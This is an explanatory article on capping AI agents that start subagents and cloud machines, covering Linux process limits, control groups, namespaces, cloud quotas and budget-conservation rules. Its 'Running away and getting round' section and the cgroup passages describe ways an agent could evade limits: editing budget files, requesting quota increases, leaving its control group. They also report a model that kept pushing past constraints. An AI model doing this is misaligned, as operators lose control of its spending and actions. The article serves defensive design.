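# Can quotas and budgets limit AI agents that launch other agents and cloud machines?

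## What has to be limited when agents start other agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a cloud provider's control interface. Some of these tools let an agent start other agents to do part of its work, and with a login to a cloud account it can rent computers to run more of them. Operating systems can limit this growth by capping the number of running programs, and cloud providers by capping what an account can rent. Agent software and billing systems add their own limits. Many of these limits cover only one machine, one account or one run, so they may not keep a group of agents spread over many machines within a total known in advance.

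A company gives an agent the ordinary task of finding which of three database settings is fastest, along with a login to the company's cloud account. The agent rents three machines, one per setting, then starts four more agents, three to run the tests and one to compare the results. Each of the four has the same login and the same tool for starting agents, so each can also rent three machines and start four agents.

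In March 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools that let an agent delegate to others, and called the pattern widely supported. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which every agent started by another has the same tools as its parent, including the ability to start more agents.

A few words need fixed meanings. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent, its *parent*, started to do part of the work. The *root* is the first agent in the tree, or the account from which it works, and a person or organisation answers for it. All the agents below the root are its descendants. An *instance* is a virtual machine that a customer rents from a cloud provider (the word never means a running copy of an agent here). The limits themselves go by these names:

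- A *process limit* is an operating system's ceiling on how many processes, roughly speaking running programs, may exist at one time on a machine or in a group.
- A *quota* is a provider's ceiling on how much of a resource one account, project or region may hold or use. AWS's *What is Service Quotas?*, from Amazon's cloud business, defines it as the maximum number of resources or operations for an account or a region.
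- A *rate limit* is a ceiling on requests or tokens per unit of time. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which providers measure a model's work.
- A *budget* is an amount of money, tokens, calls or time that a run may use up in total. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on when several agents beat one at equal cost, accepts any such unit as long as the amounts add up and are comparable between designs.
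- A *spending cap* is a budget in money that stops further use once spending reaches it. A budget alert only sends a message.

### How many at once, how many ever, how much

A limit on agents can apply to how many run at once, how deeply they nest, or how many are started in total. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for delegation in its coding agent Claude Code, treats these separately. By default, 20 subagents may run at once in a session, and they may nest three layers below the main conversation. There is no limit on the total that a session may start. If each subagent works for five minutes and is then replaced, a session can start 240 in an hour and 1,920 in an eight-hour day without ever running more than 20 at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent page for its coding agent Codex, also lists separate settings for the number of agent threads open at once and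 for how deeply they may nest.

How much agents consume is a separate question from how many are running. A single subagent that works all night may cost more than twenty that each read one file. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that searches the web with a lead agent and several subagents. It reports that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as a chat. These ratios come from mid-2025 models and one kind of work, so they will not carry over exactly, but they suggest that the number of agents is a poor guide to cost.

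The quantities connect through simple multiplication. If at most N agents or instances run at once, each uses at most r per hour, and everything stops after T hours, then

total use ≤ N × r × T.

The total is bounded only if all three factors, N, r and T, are limited. A limit of 20 concurrent instances does not cap spending if nobody switches them off. A rate limit on the whole account caps N × r but not T, so a limit of one million tokens an hour still allows 720 million in a 30-day month.

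A budget directly limits total spending. It also sets a loose limit on the number of agents ever started, as long as each one costs something. With a budget B and a minimum cost c per agent, that number cannot exceed B / c, so $500 at two cents each allows up to 25,000 agents. A budget barely limits the peak number running at once. If an instance costs $2 an hour, $500 pays for one machine for 250 hours or a thousand machines for fifteen minutes.

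| Limit | Running at once | Ever started | Total consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limit | Yes, on one machine or in one group | No | No |
| Concurrency limit on agents | Yes | No | Only with a cap on each agent's rate of use and on time |
| Quota on running instances | Yes, within one account or region | No | Only with a known price and a cap on time |
| Depth limit and fan-out limit together | Yes | Yes, if fan-out counts finished children too | Only with a budget for each agent |
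| Rate limit | No | No | Per hour, but the total grows with time |
| Budget | Loosely | Loosely, if every start has a cost | Yes |

### The growth of a tree

The table's fourth row needs some arithmetic. The *fan-out* b is the number of subagents that one agent starts, and the *depth* d is the number of generations below the root. The first generation has b members, the second has b × b, and so on, so the number of descendants is

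b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

The agent with the database task started four subagents. If each subagent also starts four, the tree has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 descendants after six generations. If every agent, including the root, rents three machines, the company has 16,383 machines, which cost $32,766 an hour at an assumed $2 each. Each agent rents only three machines and starts at most four subagents, which would not look odd on its own.

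Three quarters of the descendants are in the last generation, so a small change in depth or fan-out greatly changes the total. Lowering the depth from 6 to 5 leaves 1,364 descendants, and lowering the fan-out from 4 to 3 while keeping the depth at 6 leaves 1,092.

A *depth limit*, the maximum number of generations allowed below the root, does not by itself limit the size of the tree. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* sets a default depth of 3 and states that this prevents unbounded growth, but it only rules out an endless chain of generations. A tree of depth 3 has 84 descendants with a fan-out of 4, and 1,010,100 with a fan-out of 100. If fan-out is unlimited, the number of descendants has no maximum, and the root could start a million children without exceeding the depth limit.

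A fan-out limit without a depth limit does not cap the total number of agents. Even if the fan-out limit is 1, the strictest value that still allows delegation, each agent can start a successor, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

So both limits are needed. The fan-out limit also has to count every child an agent ever starts. If it counts only children that are still running, each child that finishes frees a place for another, and the formula then gives only the maximum number of agents running at once, not the total that run in a week.

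The context window (the text a model can take in at once) limits how many children a parent agent can usefully start, because the parent has to read their reports, but it doesn't stop the parent from starting more. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* shows that if the window holds W tokens and each report takes m, the parent can read at most W / m reports, rounded down. A window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 2,000 would give 100. The paper treats this as a condition on useful designs, and it shows that spreading the reports over several levels allows more agents: if each agent starts b children, a tree of depth L can have b^L agents in its last generation. A parent that has gone wrong may also start children whose reports it never reads.

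### A limit on each member and a limit on the whole tree

A limit on each agent caps the total only if the number of agents is also limited. If a tree has n agents and each may use q, the total can reach n × q. With a budget of $5 each, the 5,461 agents above could spend $27,305.

Docker, which makes a widely used system for packaging software, designed the budgets in its agent tool around this point. In Docker's *Budget*, all agents that share a named budget draw on the same total, and a budget for the whole run also covers every subagent. Docker's reason is that if each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents, and "the ceiling would mean nothing for exactly the workloads that most need one".

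OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, counts active children separately for each agent. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent may by default have 5 active children, to a depth of 5, and nested agents don't share slots with the root. These defaults permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents active at once. The limit on children can be raised to 20, which permits more than three million subagents with the depth still at 5, though a computer would presumably run out of resources long before that. The permitted total is therefore far larger than either number in the settings file.

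Cloud quotas also multiply with the number of accounts and regions. AWS's *REL01-BP02 Manage service quotas across accounts and regions* says that AWS tracks quotas per account and, unless otherwise noted, separately for each region. With a quota of 100 instances per account in each region, three accounts using four regions could run 1,200 instances.

The test for any limit, whatever it counts, is whether everything a descendant uses also counts against the limit of every ancestor, up to the root. A limit that works this way is a *hierarchical limit*. Five agents or five thousand then share the root's limit, so nobody has to know how many agents there are to cap their total use.

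Some existing limits pass this test. The Linux kernel's *Process Number Controller* counts the processes in all child groups toward the parent group's total, which helps an operating system stop a program that copies itself without end. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, takes a child's allowance out of its parent's, so the two cannot spend the same money twice. In Claude Code, Anthropic counts requests from subagents and from the main conversation toward the same usage limits.

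But a tree of agents can be limited in one resource and not in another. The money limit in Docker's pot counts only the price of model responses, and only when the software has a price for them. If a subagent uses its cloud login to rent three machines, the rent appears on the cloud bill but doesn't count toward that limit. An operator therefore has to check the limits on tokens, processes and instances separately.

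The level at which a shared budget is set also matters. Docker's budget covers every descendant within a session, but each new session starts with a fresh budget. Over a month, it therefore limits each session separately, and the total allowed grows with n, which is now the number of sessions.

### Running away and getting round

Whether a limit is good enough depends on the threat. The milder threat is a *runaway*, in which an agent starts too much by mistake. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. According to *Infinite Agentic Loops* (Vaughan, 2026), the usual cause is a stopping condition that is missing, misconfigured or left to the model's judgement. The loop then runs until a rate limit, a token budget or the monthly bill ends it.

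Anthropic corrected its system mainly by changing the prompt, which told the lead agent to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for direct comparisons and more than ten only for complex research. This guidance makes the lead agent less likely to start too many subagents, but it doesn't enforce a limit, because a prompt can't prevent the system from starting a fifty-first subagent if the model requests one.

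An enforced limit can be crude and still stop a runaway tree of agents. When an agent reaches the limit, its next request fails and the tree stops growing. Cloud quotas suit this purpose. AWS says in *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) that they protect customers from unintentional spend, and in *How do I increase my service quotas* that they prevent accidental provisioning.

The harder threat is *evasion*, where an agent works to get round the limit. An agent can do this without malice if it treats the limit as one more obstacle to finishing its task. OpenAI encountered a version of this in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a newer model, trained for very long tasks, often kept trying when it ran into a constraint, where earlier models had stopped, and that the company paused access to the model until it had built new safeguards.

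A limit that stops a runaway agent may not stop one that tries to evade it. AWS lets customers request a higher quota through its programming interface, and its support staff may approve or deny the request. This makes no difference for an agent stuck in a loop, which requests more machines but not a larger quota. An agent determined to finish its task might request the increase, and the quota then holds only if its login lacks permission to make the request or the reviewer denies it. Docker's budget ends the run without offering to continue, and users raise it by editing the configuration file. This stops a runaway agent, but an agent trying to evade the budget could raise it if it can edit that file.

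## How do operating systems stop a program that copies itself without end?

Runaway copying is a much older problem than AI agents. A *fork bomb* is a program that does nothing except start copies of itself. The name comes from `fork`, the call by which a program on Linux and related systems gets the kernel, the core of the operating system, to create a new process. The new process is a copy of the old one and continues from the same point in the program, so a loop of one line is enough:

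1. The first process calls `fork`. Two processes now exist, both at the same point in the loop.
2. Both go round the loop and call `fork` again, which makes four.
3. The number doubles with each round, to 1,024 after ten rounds and 32,768 after fifteen.

The kernel lists every process in a *process table*, which has room for a limited number. Once the table is full, `fork` fails for every program on the machine. An administrator usually has to start another program to stop the bomb, and that fails too. Killing one copy frees a place in the table, but the remaining copies keep calling `fork` and soon fill it. The machine may become too slow to use before the table fills, because thousands of looping copies leave little processor time for other programs. Memory usually takes longer to run out, since a new process shares its parent's memory until one of them changes it.

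Self-copying programs go back at least to 1969, when users of a Burroughs 5500 computer at the University of Washington reported one called RABBITS. A similar program called Wabbit, possibly its descendant, ran on an IBM System/360 around 1978.

A fork bomb copies itself in a loop. When `fork` fails, the loop calls it again, and the program never tries another way to grow. Any limit that covers all the copies will therefore stop its growth.

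### A limit for each user

The older defence on Linux is a cap on the number of processes that one user may have at a time. The cap is called `RLIMIT_NPROC`, and the command `ulimit -u` shows its value. According to the Linux manual, in the online copy kept by CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, the limit applies to the caller's real user ID, the number that identifies the user who started a program. Linux actually counts threads, the separate lines of execution inside a process, so a program with 20 threads counts as 20 towards the limit. While the user's count is at or above the limit, `fork` fails with an error that means "try again".

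Suppose a user with a limit of 30 processes already has 10 running and starts a fork bomb. The bomb reaches 20 processes and stops growing. Those 20 keep looping and wasting processor time, but the process table still has room, so an administrator can log in and kill them.

Each process has its own limit, which its children inherit, but the operating system checks that limit against the total number of processes the user is running. If a user has 50 processes, one with a limit of 30 cannot start another, but one with a limit of 200 can. This mismatch caused trouble later, when people began to run many containers under one user.

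According to the manual, the limit doesn't apply to the administrator (user ID 0, called root on Linux) or to processes with either of two special privileges. An agent that runs as root, perhaps because that made its tools easier to install, can start as many processes as the machine can hold.

The operating system also counts processes separately for each user ID, so a program that can run under five IDs can have 500 processes despite a limit of 100 per ID. An ordinary process can't switch to another user's ID at will, which made this weakness tolerable for a long time. It matters more on a system where processes can obtain new identities.

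Even for one user, the limit has not always been exact. In *RLIMIT_NPROC in ucounts fixups* (2022), a set of proposed kernel fixes, Koutný pointed out that `fork` seemed to check the process count before raising it. If a user has 99 processes out of 100 and two of them call `fork` at the same moment, both can read the count as 99 and succeed. Koutný called the limit "rather advisory" for this reason. An extra process or two hardly matters when stopping a fork bomb, but it would matter if each one cost a lot of money.

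### A limit for each group and everything below it

*Control groups* offer a better boundary. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together, and groups can contain other groups. A new process starts in its parent's group, whatever user ID it runs under. Since version 4.3, from late 2015, the Linux kernel's documentation has described a limit on the number of processes in a group, set in a file called `pids.max`. This limit is separate from the memory limit because a program can easily use up all the process numbers without exceeding its memory limit.

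A group's count includes the processes in all the groups below it, so when a process calls `fork`, the kernel checks the limits on its group and on every group above it. The call fails if the new process would exceed any of those limits.

Suppose an operator puts an agent's tools in a parent group with a limit of 100. The parent has no processes of its own and contains two child groups, *search* and *test*, each with a limit of 80.

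| Event | *search* (limit 80) | *test* (limit 80) | Parent (limit 100) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *search* starts 80 processes | 80 | 0 | 80 | All start |
| *search* tries one more | 80 | 0 | 80 | Fails at the limit of *search* |
| *test* starts 20 processes | 80 | 20 | 100 | All start |
| *test* tries one more | 80 | 20 | 100 | Fails at the parent's limit |
| Five processes in *search* end, then *test* starts five | 75 | 25 | 100 | All start |

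The two children's limits add up to 160, but the parent's limit keeps the total number of processes from passing 100. An operator can set the children's limits too high without raising that maximum, or forget to set them, which matters because new groups have no limit of their own by default. If something in *search* created a thousand groups below it, all their processes would still count toward the 80 for *search* and the 100 for the parent.

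The parent's limit can't share the places fairly. A fork bomb in *search* takes 80 of them and leaves *test* with 20, although the operator wrote 80 in *test*'s settings file. Limits of 50 and 50 would keep half for each group, but would leave places idle when only one group is busy.

The Linux kernel's documentation illustrates the rule with a parent group that has a limit of 2. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, moves itself into a child group that has no limit. It then tries to start two more programs at once and fails, because the parent's count is already too high. The documentation adds that no call to `fork` can take a group over its limit, which is a stronger guarantee than Koutný found for the per-user count.

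The kernel doesn't apply the limit when existing processes are moved between groups. An administrator can move 30 more processes into the full parent group, which then holds 130, and no process in it can start another until the number falls below 100. Moves out of the group are a bigger concern for containing an agent. A process with permission to move itself to a group outside the parent stops counting toward the 100 once it moves, and a process that can write to `pids.max` can raise the limit. The limit can therefore contain an agent that tries to evade it only if the agent lacks both permissions.

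An administrator can also use this freedom to change settings to clear up after a runaway program, by setting a group's limit to zero while the group is full of processes. The existing processes keep running but can't start replacements, so the administrator can kill them one at a time. A counter in another file shows how often `fork` has failed because the group or one of its ancestors was full. Thousands of failures in a minute would be a good sign that something is looping.

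### New identities, and who pays for them

Linux also lets ordinary processes obtain new identities. A *user namespace* gives a set of processes their own user IDs, which the kernel translates into IDs on the machine outside. A process can be user 1000 outside the namespace and appear as the administrator inside it. Container systems, which run each program with its own view of the machine, use this to let a program manage its container without power over the rest of the machine. Processes without special privileges have been able to create user namespaces since Linux 3.8, according to Karlosoft's *Manual of USER_NAMESPACES(7) (v4.06)*.

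A namespace can contain many users. If an administrator has reserved a range of outside IDs for somebody, that person's namespace can map its inside IDs to them. Each outside ID used to have its own process count, so somebody with a limit of 100 and a thousand IDs could run 100,000 processes, none of which appeared in the namespace creator's own count.

Capping the number of namespaces would only partly help. Since version 4.9, the Linux kernel has had per-user limits on the number of namespaces of each type, according to the manual on man.cx. But ten namespaces with 100 processes each could still hold 1,000 processes.

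The kernel developers chose to change the counting, though they set out to solve a nearly opposite problem, in which a limit blocks a harmless program. *Count rlimits in each user namespace* (Gladkov, 2021) gives the example of a program that never starts another process. A service runs this program in two containers under the same user ID and, as a precaution, sets the process limit to 1 in each. The program starts in the first container but fails to start in the second, because the kernel compares the second container's limit of 1 with a count that covers both containers. Running each container under a different user ID would avoid the clash, but it makes file ownership awkward when files move between containers.

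The old count spanned containers, so it did not give people the strict limit they wanted inside each one. It also counted each identity separately, which let somebody with several identities exceed the limit for one. A separate count for each container would have fixed the first problem but made the second worse.

Gladkov's design keeps a separate count of each user's processes in each namespace. Every new process adds one to its user's count in its own namespace. It also adds one to the count of the user who created that namespace, in the namespace outside it, and so on up to the machine's original namespace. The patch does this with a short loop. The limit in force when a user creates a namespace caps the number of processes inside it, and the kernel treats a limit as exceeded if the count is too high at any level.

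Suppose a user with a limit of 100 processes is already running ten when they create a namespace with five identities. Under the old count, each identity could have run 100 processes, for a total of 500. Under the new rule, the five identities share the 90 processes left in their creator's limit. If one of them creates another namespace, the processes in it count toward the same 90.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, at first saw no need for a tree of counts. In a January 2021 discussion of an earlier version of Gladkov's patches, he agreed that creating a namespace shouldn't expand a user's hard limit, but he thought one count per user would be enough if each container could set its own limit below the user's. Eric Biederman, who maintains the user-namespace code, replied with the two-container example. If each container's limit is 1 and the single count is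 2, the second container fails no matter how the limits are arranged. Each container needs its own count for its limit to be meaningful, and the level above needs a total to enforce the outer limit.

Biederman (2021) gave both purposes in *ucounts*, the request to include the finished work in the kernel. The change held a namespace to the limits of the user who created it and let users set stricter limits inside it. The following February, in *How should rlimits, suid exec, and capabilities interact?*, Biederman (2022) described the aim mainly as making sure that the process limit "cannot be escaped by creating a user namespace".

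The same message shows how a process can be counted against the wrong user. Linux charges processes to the real user ID but checks most permissions against the effective user ID. Certain programs installed with administrator rights can swap the two IDs. Their processes then have an ordinary user's permissions but count against the administrator, who is exempt from the limit. Charging the ancestors works only if the first charge is correct.

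The rule's code needed further repairs. Koutný found errors in its enforcement in early 2022, and one of the resulting fixes corrected a limit that allowed one process too many. A user then reported that the recursive limit stopped a working setup, because the kernel had begun to enforce limits inside namespaces created by the administrator, whose own processes had never been subject to them. Biederman removed the limit in that case in a later set of fixes, *ucounts* (2022). The rule therefore still doesn't cap the total for a tree of namespaces created by the machine's administrator. Koutný thought the motivating example was odd anyway, since control groups could already cap the processes in each container.

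A new user namespace is much like a new account with a provider, because each is a new identity whose count starts at zero. The fix worked because the kernel creates every namespace itself and can record the creator at that moment. The manual page *user_namespaces(7)* describes such a record of ownership. Nobody can create a namespace without leaving this record, so the kernel can always count the namespace's usage against its creator. A cloud provider that opens an account for a stranger may have no such record.

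### What the count on one machine leaves out

The kernel counts only the processes on its own machine, but an agent's most expensive work often happens elsewhere. When an agent calls a model in a provider's data centre, the local machine sends some text and waits. The waiting process counts as one process whether the model gives a short answer or works for an hour on costly hardware. A limit of 100 processes therefore doesn't limit how many tokens those processes can buy.

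Renting an instance creates another gap, because the new machine has its own kernel, which starts a new process count separate from the one on the machine that ordered it. The first kernel handled the order as an ordinary network message. If the company with the database task had set a limit of 100 processes on every machine, the 16,383 machines in the full tree could still have run 1,638,300 processes. Someone would also have had to make sure that every new machine started with the limit in place, because control groups have none by default. To limit the number of machines, the company needs a count kept by the cloud provider, such as a quota.

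An agent may not need many processes to direct a large tree of other agents. A single thread can keep thousands of network connections open and deal with each reply as it arrives. A program written this way could direct a thousand remote agents, each with its own instructions and tools, while the kernel reported a count of 1 in the group's `pids.current` file.

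## How can a budget be divided among subagents without the total growing?

A budget in money or tokens can cover work that a machine's process count misses, as long as a program records each charge and can refuse the next one. The difficulty is dividing the budget among subagents, because giving each one the full amount would multiply the total.

The *conservation rule* prevents this growth. What an agent uses itself, plus what it allots to its children, may not exceed what it received. For an agent A with a budget B(A), its own use u(A) and children K₁ to Kₙ, this means

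u(A) + B(K₁) + … + B(Kₙ) ≤ B(A).

An agent's own use is what it spends on its own work, such as calls to a model. No budget may be negative, and the rule must hold for every agent in the tree at all times.

Suppose the company with the database task gives the root agent $100. The root keeps $20 and gives $20 to each of its four subagents. Each subagent keeps $8 and starts four more agents with $3 each. The root can then spend $20, the four subagents $32 in total, and the 16 agents below them $48 in total, which adds up to $100.

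### Why the total stays within the root's budget

Let S(A) be the total that A and its descendants use. We can prove that S(A) ≤ B(A) for every agent A by induction, starting with the agents that have no children and working up the tree.

1. If A has no children, S(A) is just u(A), and the rule keeps that within B(A).
2. If A has children and the claim already holds for each of them, no child's subtree uses more than the child's budget. So S(A) = u(A) + S(K₁) + … + S(Kₙ) ≤ u(A) + B(K₁) + … + B(Kₙ), and the rule keeps this last sum within B(A).
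3. The tree contains a finite number of agents at any moment, so repeating step 2 eventually reaches the root, and S(root) ≤ B(root).

The proof holds for any fan-out and depth, so an operator who enforces the rule can cap the tree's spending without knowing how many agents it will contain. Refunds are also safe, as long as the child can no longer spend the money it returns. For example, a child that finishes with $12 left can return it, and the parent can allot it again.

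The rule for dividing a budget must count the parent's own use, which is easy to leave out. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, describe a coding system in which each agent's budget has six parts: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. Their full proof starts with a rule that only requires the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. Under that rule, total use could reach the parent's budget plus the parent's own use, so they add the parent's use to the rule to complete the proof.

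Under the weaker rule, the root could spend its $100 and also allot $100 to its children, who could together do the same. Each generation could spend the full $100, so a root and six generations below it could spend $700 in total.

Even the paper's worked example leaves the parent with too few iterations. An orchestrator has 30 iterations, 100 tool calls, 500,000 tokens and 5 retries. It hands work to a researcher, a coder and a tester, whose budgets add up to 30 iterations, 100 calls, 160,000 tokens and 5 retries. The children's budgets fit within the parent's, but under the repaired rule the orchestrator has no iterations left in which to use its remaining 340,000 tokens.

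Talluri and colleagues' software adds up the allocations before any model runs and rejects a plan that exceeds the total budget. This catches a bad division before any of the budget is spent. But the parent's own usage is still unknown at that point, so the check works only if the plan sets aside a fixed amount for it.

Some limits, such as deadlines, don't need to be divided. If three subagents with limits of 120, 60 and 30 seconds run in parallel, they finish within 120 seconds, although their limits add up to 210. It is enough that no subagent's deadline is later than its parent's.

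### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers only the charges that some program records. If u(A) leaves out the rent for cloud machines, the inequality still holds for the recorded charges, but the company pays more than those charges show. The agent library *Concordat* records tokens and tool calls itself but has no list of model prices, so its dollar budgets work only if the application built on it enters each amount.

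Only an agent's parent may add to its budget; otherwise, the root's budget no longer limits the total. KeyKOS, an operating system designed for a commercial computing service and in production use from January 1983, enforced this rule with separate permissions. Hardy (1985) explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* that programs act through *keys*, each carrying certain powers over one object. A *meter* is an object that counts down as programs use processor time. A meter key lets its holder use that time and create further meters below, but refilling the meter takes a different key. A program can therefore divide its time among many others but cannot give itself more. It gains nothing by refilling a meter it has created, because every meter above also counts down and eventually reaches zero.

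Version 0.0.3 of the *Concordat* library let an agent enlarge its own budget by allotting a negative amount to a child. A parent with 50,000 tokens could allot −20,000, and subtracting that negative number left the parent with 70,000. The two balances still added up to 50,000, so a check on the sum would have missed the error. But a child can't use a negative number of tokens, so the pair could use 70,000 in total. Version 0.0.4 accepts only finite amounts of zero or more. The library also forbids giving a child an unlimited allowance of anything its parent has in limited supply.

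Copying an allotment can break the rule too. Suppose a subagent receives its $20 as a code that several services accept as payment, and passes the code to three children. If each service checks the code independently, the four agents can spend $80. Programs in KeyKOS can copy their keys freely, but two keys to the same meter draw on the same count, so copying a key creates no extra time.

Designers of software agents faced this problem in the early 1990s. Telescript, from the company General Magic, ran agents that travelled between computers on a network, and some of them could clone themselves. The mailing-list message *More crypto in real life* (1994) describes the *permit* each agent carried, which set a maximum lifetime, a maximum size and an allowance of resources measured in "teleclicks", and determined whether the agent could clone itself. According to the message, permits were needed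 because misprogrammed agents could run up charges for their users and malicious ones could harm service providers. These reasons match the threats of runaway and evasion. A patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman also presents permits as protection against unauthorised and accidental overuse.

The Telescript designers had something like a fork bomb in mind. *Info on Telescript* says secure permits are crucial to stop agents from cloning themselves until something crashes, and the lecture slide *Telescript agents* lists the right to create other agents as a separate field of the permit. *Back to the Future*, a much later account by spellboundproductions, says the software that ran the agents destroyed any agent that tried to exceed its limits.

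Giving each agent a permit doesn't limit the total that an agent and its clones can use, unless the system deducts each clone's allowance from its creator's or denies agents the right to clone themselves.

### How many agents one budget allows

If each agent uses at least c of the root's budget B, the conservation rule limits the number of agents ever started to B / c. However the parents divide the budget, n agents together use at least n × c, and their total use can't exceed B.

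With $100 and a minimum of 5 cents per agent, the tree can contain at most 2,000 agents, including the root. They could form a single chain, or the root could have 1,999 children. In the tree where each agent starts four more, the root and the first five generations contain 1,365 agents and cost at least $68.25. A full sixth generation would raise the minimum cost to $273.05, so at most 635 of its 4,096 agents could start.

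The bound fails if an agent can exist without a charge. A program that starts and waits without calling a model uses no tokens, so a token budget doesn't limit how many can run. An operator can fix this by deducting a fee from the budget at every start, even if nobody pays real money. If each start deducts $1 from a $100 budget, the tree can have at most 100 agents, however little each one does.

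### Moving the money or charging every ancestor

Software can enforce the conservation rule by moving an allotment out of the parent's balance when the child starts. The child then spends from its own balance and returns what is left when it finishes. Alternatively, the software can subtract each charge from the balances of the agent and all its ancestors, and refuse the charge if any of those balances is too low. Linux control groups count processes in much the same way, and in both cases the children's limits may add up to more than the root's.

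Moving money into a separate balance for each subagent tends to leave some of it idle. Suppose a parent has $80 for four tasks and gives each subagent $20. Two tasks need $5 each and the other two need $30 each, for a total of $70. The larger tasks stop at $20 while $30 sits unused in the other two balances. If the smaller tasks finish early, the parent can collect that $30 and pass it on, but the larger tasks wait until then. If all four subagents instead drew on the parent's $80, every task would finish. But a runaway subagent could then spend the whole $80 before the others had done anything, unless it had its own limit.

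Charging every ancestor for each call requires much more coordination than moving allotments at the start and returning the leftovers at the end. If each agent in the full tree of 5,461 makes 50 model calls, there are 273,050 charges. Subtracting each charge from the agent's own balance and every ancestor's balance takes about 1.8 million changes, and all 273,050 charges have to reach the root's balance. With allotments, there are about 295,000 changes, and the root's balance changes only 58 times, once for each of its own 50 calls and once for each of its four allotments and four refunds.

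The difference matters when agents run on many machines. An agent that holds its own allotment can keep working while cut off from the root. If every charge needs the root's approval, an agent that is cut off has to stop or spend money that nobody has counted.

KeyKOS managed storage with *space banks*. A program obtains storage from a bank, which can have inferior banks below it. Storage obtained from an inferior bank also counts against every bank above it. In the mailing-list message *Re: Approaches to storage allocation*, Shapiro (2005), who designed a successor to KeyKOS, explains that the smallest limit on the way up the tree takes effect. A bank with a limit of 2 may have a child with a limit of 18, or with no limit of its own, but the child can still obtain no more than 2. One server program keeps all the banks, so it can check the whole chain without switching to another program.

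Shapiro objected to dividing resources in advance, arguing that nobody can set a sensible limit for a program without knowing how much it needs. "Either you know what the space requirement is or quotas are stupid", he wrote. He recommended running each program in its own unlimited bank, below a limited one, and destroying the unlimited bank if the program went wrong. This frees all the storage allocated from it.

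The advice suits storage and rented machines better than money. An operator who shuts down a subagent's instances gets that quota back, but can't recover money the subagent has already spent on tokens. A budget in money therefore has to stop the agent before it spends too much.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) combines the two designs in a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency. A subagent's limits come out of the parent's remaining budget, and each payment by the subagent also reduces the parent's budget. Taken literally, this counts the same money twice. If the parent reserves $20 for a subagent that spends $15, the parent's budget falls by $35. Total spending stays within the original budget, but some money goes unused unless the software takes each payment out of the reservation.

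AESP also requires a person to sign a certificate for each subagent before it can start. By default, subagents may nest five levels deep. Each currency has a separate budget and the software doesn't convert between them, so a limit of $500 in each of three dollar-backed currencies allows $1,500 of spending. The budgets also renew every day, week or month, so the conservation rule limits spending in each period, but the total still grows over time. Wang has published software and a plan for measuring how well the protocol works, but no results yet.

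### Ethereum gas

The blockchain Ethereum applies a similar rule to programs written by strangers. Its network runs small programs called contracts, and each operation costs a number of units called *gas*. Whoever sends a transaction sets a limit on its gas and pays for the amount used. A contract can call other contracts, which can call more, so a single transaction can produce a large tree of calls.

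The calling contract sets how much of its remaining gas a call may use, and any unused gas goes back to the caller when the call ends. The calls in a transaction run one after another, so two of them never draw on a balance at once. Together, the contracts can't use more gas than the sender allowed, however many take part.

Under Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150 (EIP-150), which took effect in 2016, a contract can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. If the call uses up everything it received, the caller still has at least 1/64 with which to handle the failure. The rule also makes long chains of calls run dry, because after k nested calls the share that remains is at most

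(63/64)^k.

For k = 340 this is 0.0047, or about 0.5%. A transaction that began with 10 million units of gas would have at most about 47,000 left at that depth, and in practice less, because each call also uses gas. Ethereum also has a fixed limit of 1,024 nested calls. Only about one unit would be left at that depth, so a chain of calls runs out of gas long before it reaches that limit.

This works as a depth limit that grows slowly with the budget. If each agent could pass on at most half of what it had, $100 would fall below the 5-cent minimum in the eleventh generation, and $200 would last only one more generation.

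### When nobody knows the cost in advance

Before an Ethereum operation runs, the network can calculate how much gas it needs and reject it if the contract doesn't have enough left. The cost of a model call is less predictable because the provider charges for the tokens the model reads and writes, and nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) still applies the conservation rule to language-model agents. It mentions a team that was billed $47,000 after two of its four agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. At a steady rate, that is about $178 an hour, so a $500 budget for the whole group would have ended the exchange in under three hours.

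In Ye and Tan's framework, a parent gives each child a contract with limits on tokens, calls, time and other resources. The parent can divide its budget equally, by the estimated difficulty of each task, or by what the children request, up to a cap. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve. Agents that finish return their unused budget to a shared pool.

Reserves and fan-out together shrink the allotments quickly. If every agent keeps 10% and divides the rest equally among four children, $100 at the root leaves 5.8 cents for each agent in the fifth generation and 1.3 cents in the sixth. If each agent costs at least 5 cents, the sixth generation can't start.

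Ye and Tan tested the division of budgets on 50 research topics. For each topic, a researcher, an analyser and a reporter worked in turn with a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. They report no violations of the conservation rule in the 50 runs, meaning that the allotments never added up to more than the total. Because the software checks that sum when it hands out the allotments, the result shows that it divided the budget correctly, but not that the agents stayed within their shares.

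In one run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, although the agent had exceeded its limit by 40%. They explain elsewhere in the paper that providers report token use only when a call ends, so the software can block the next call but can't interrupt the current one. A reserve of 10 to 15% on 100,000 tokens, or 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, would not quite have covered the extra 16,000.

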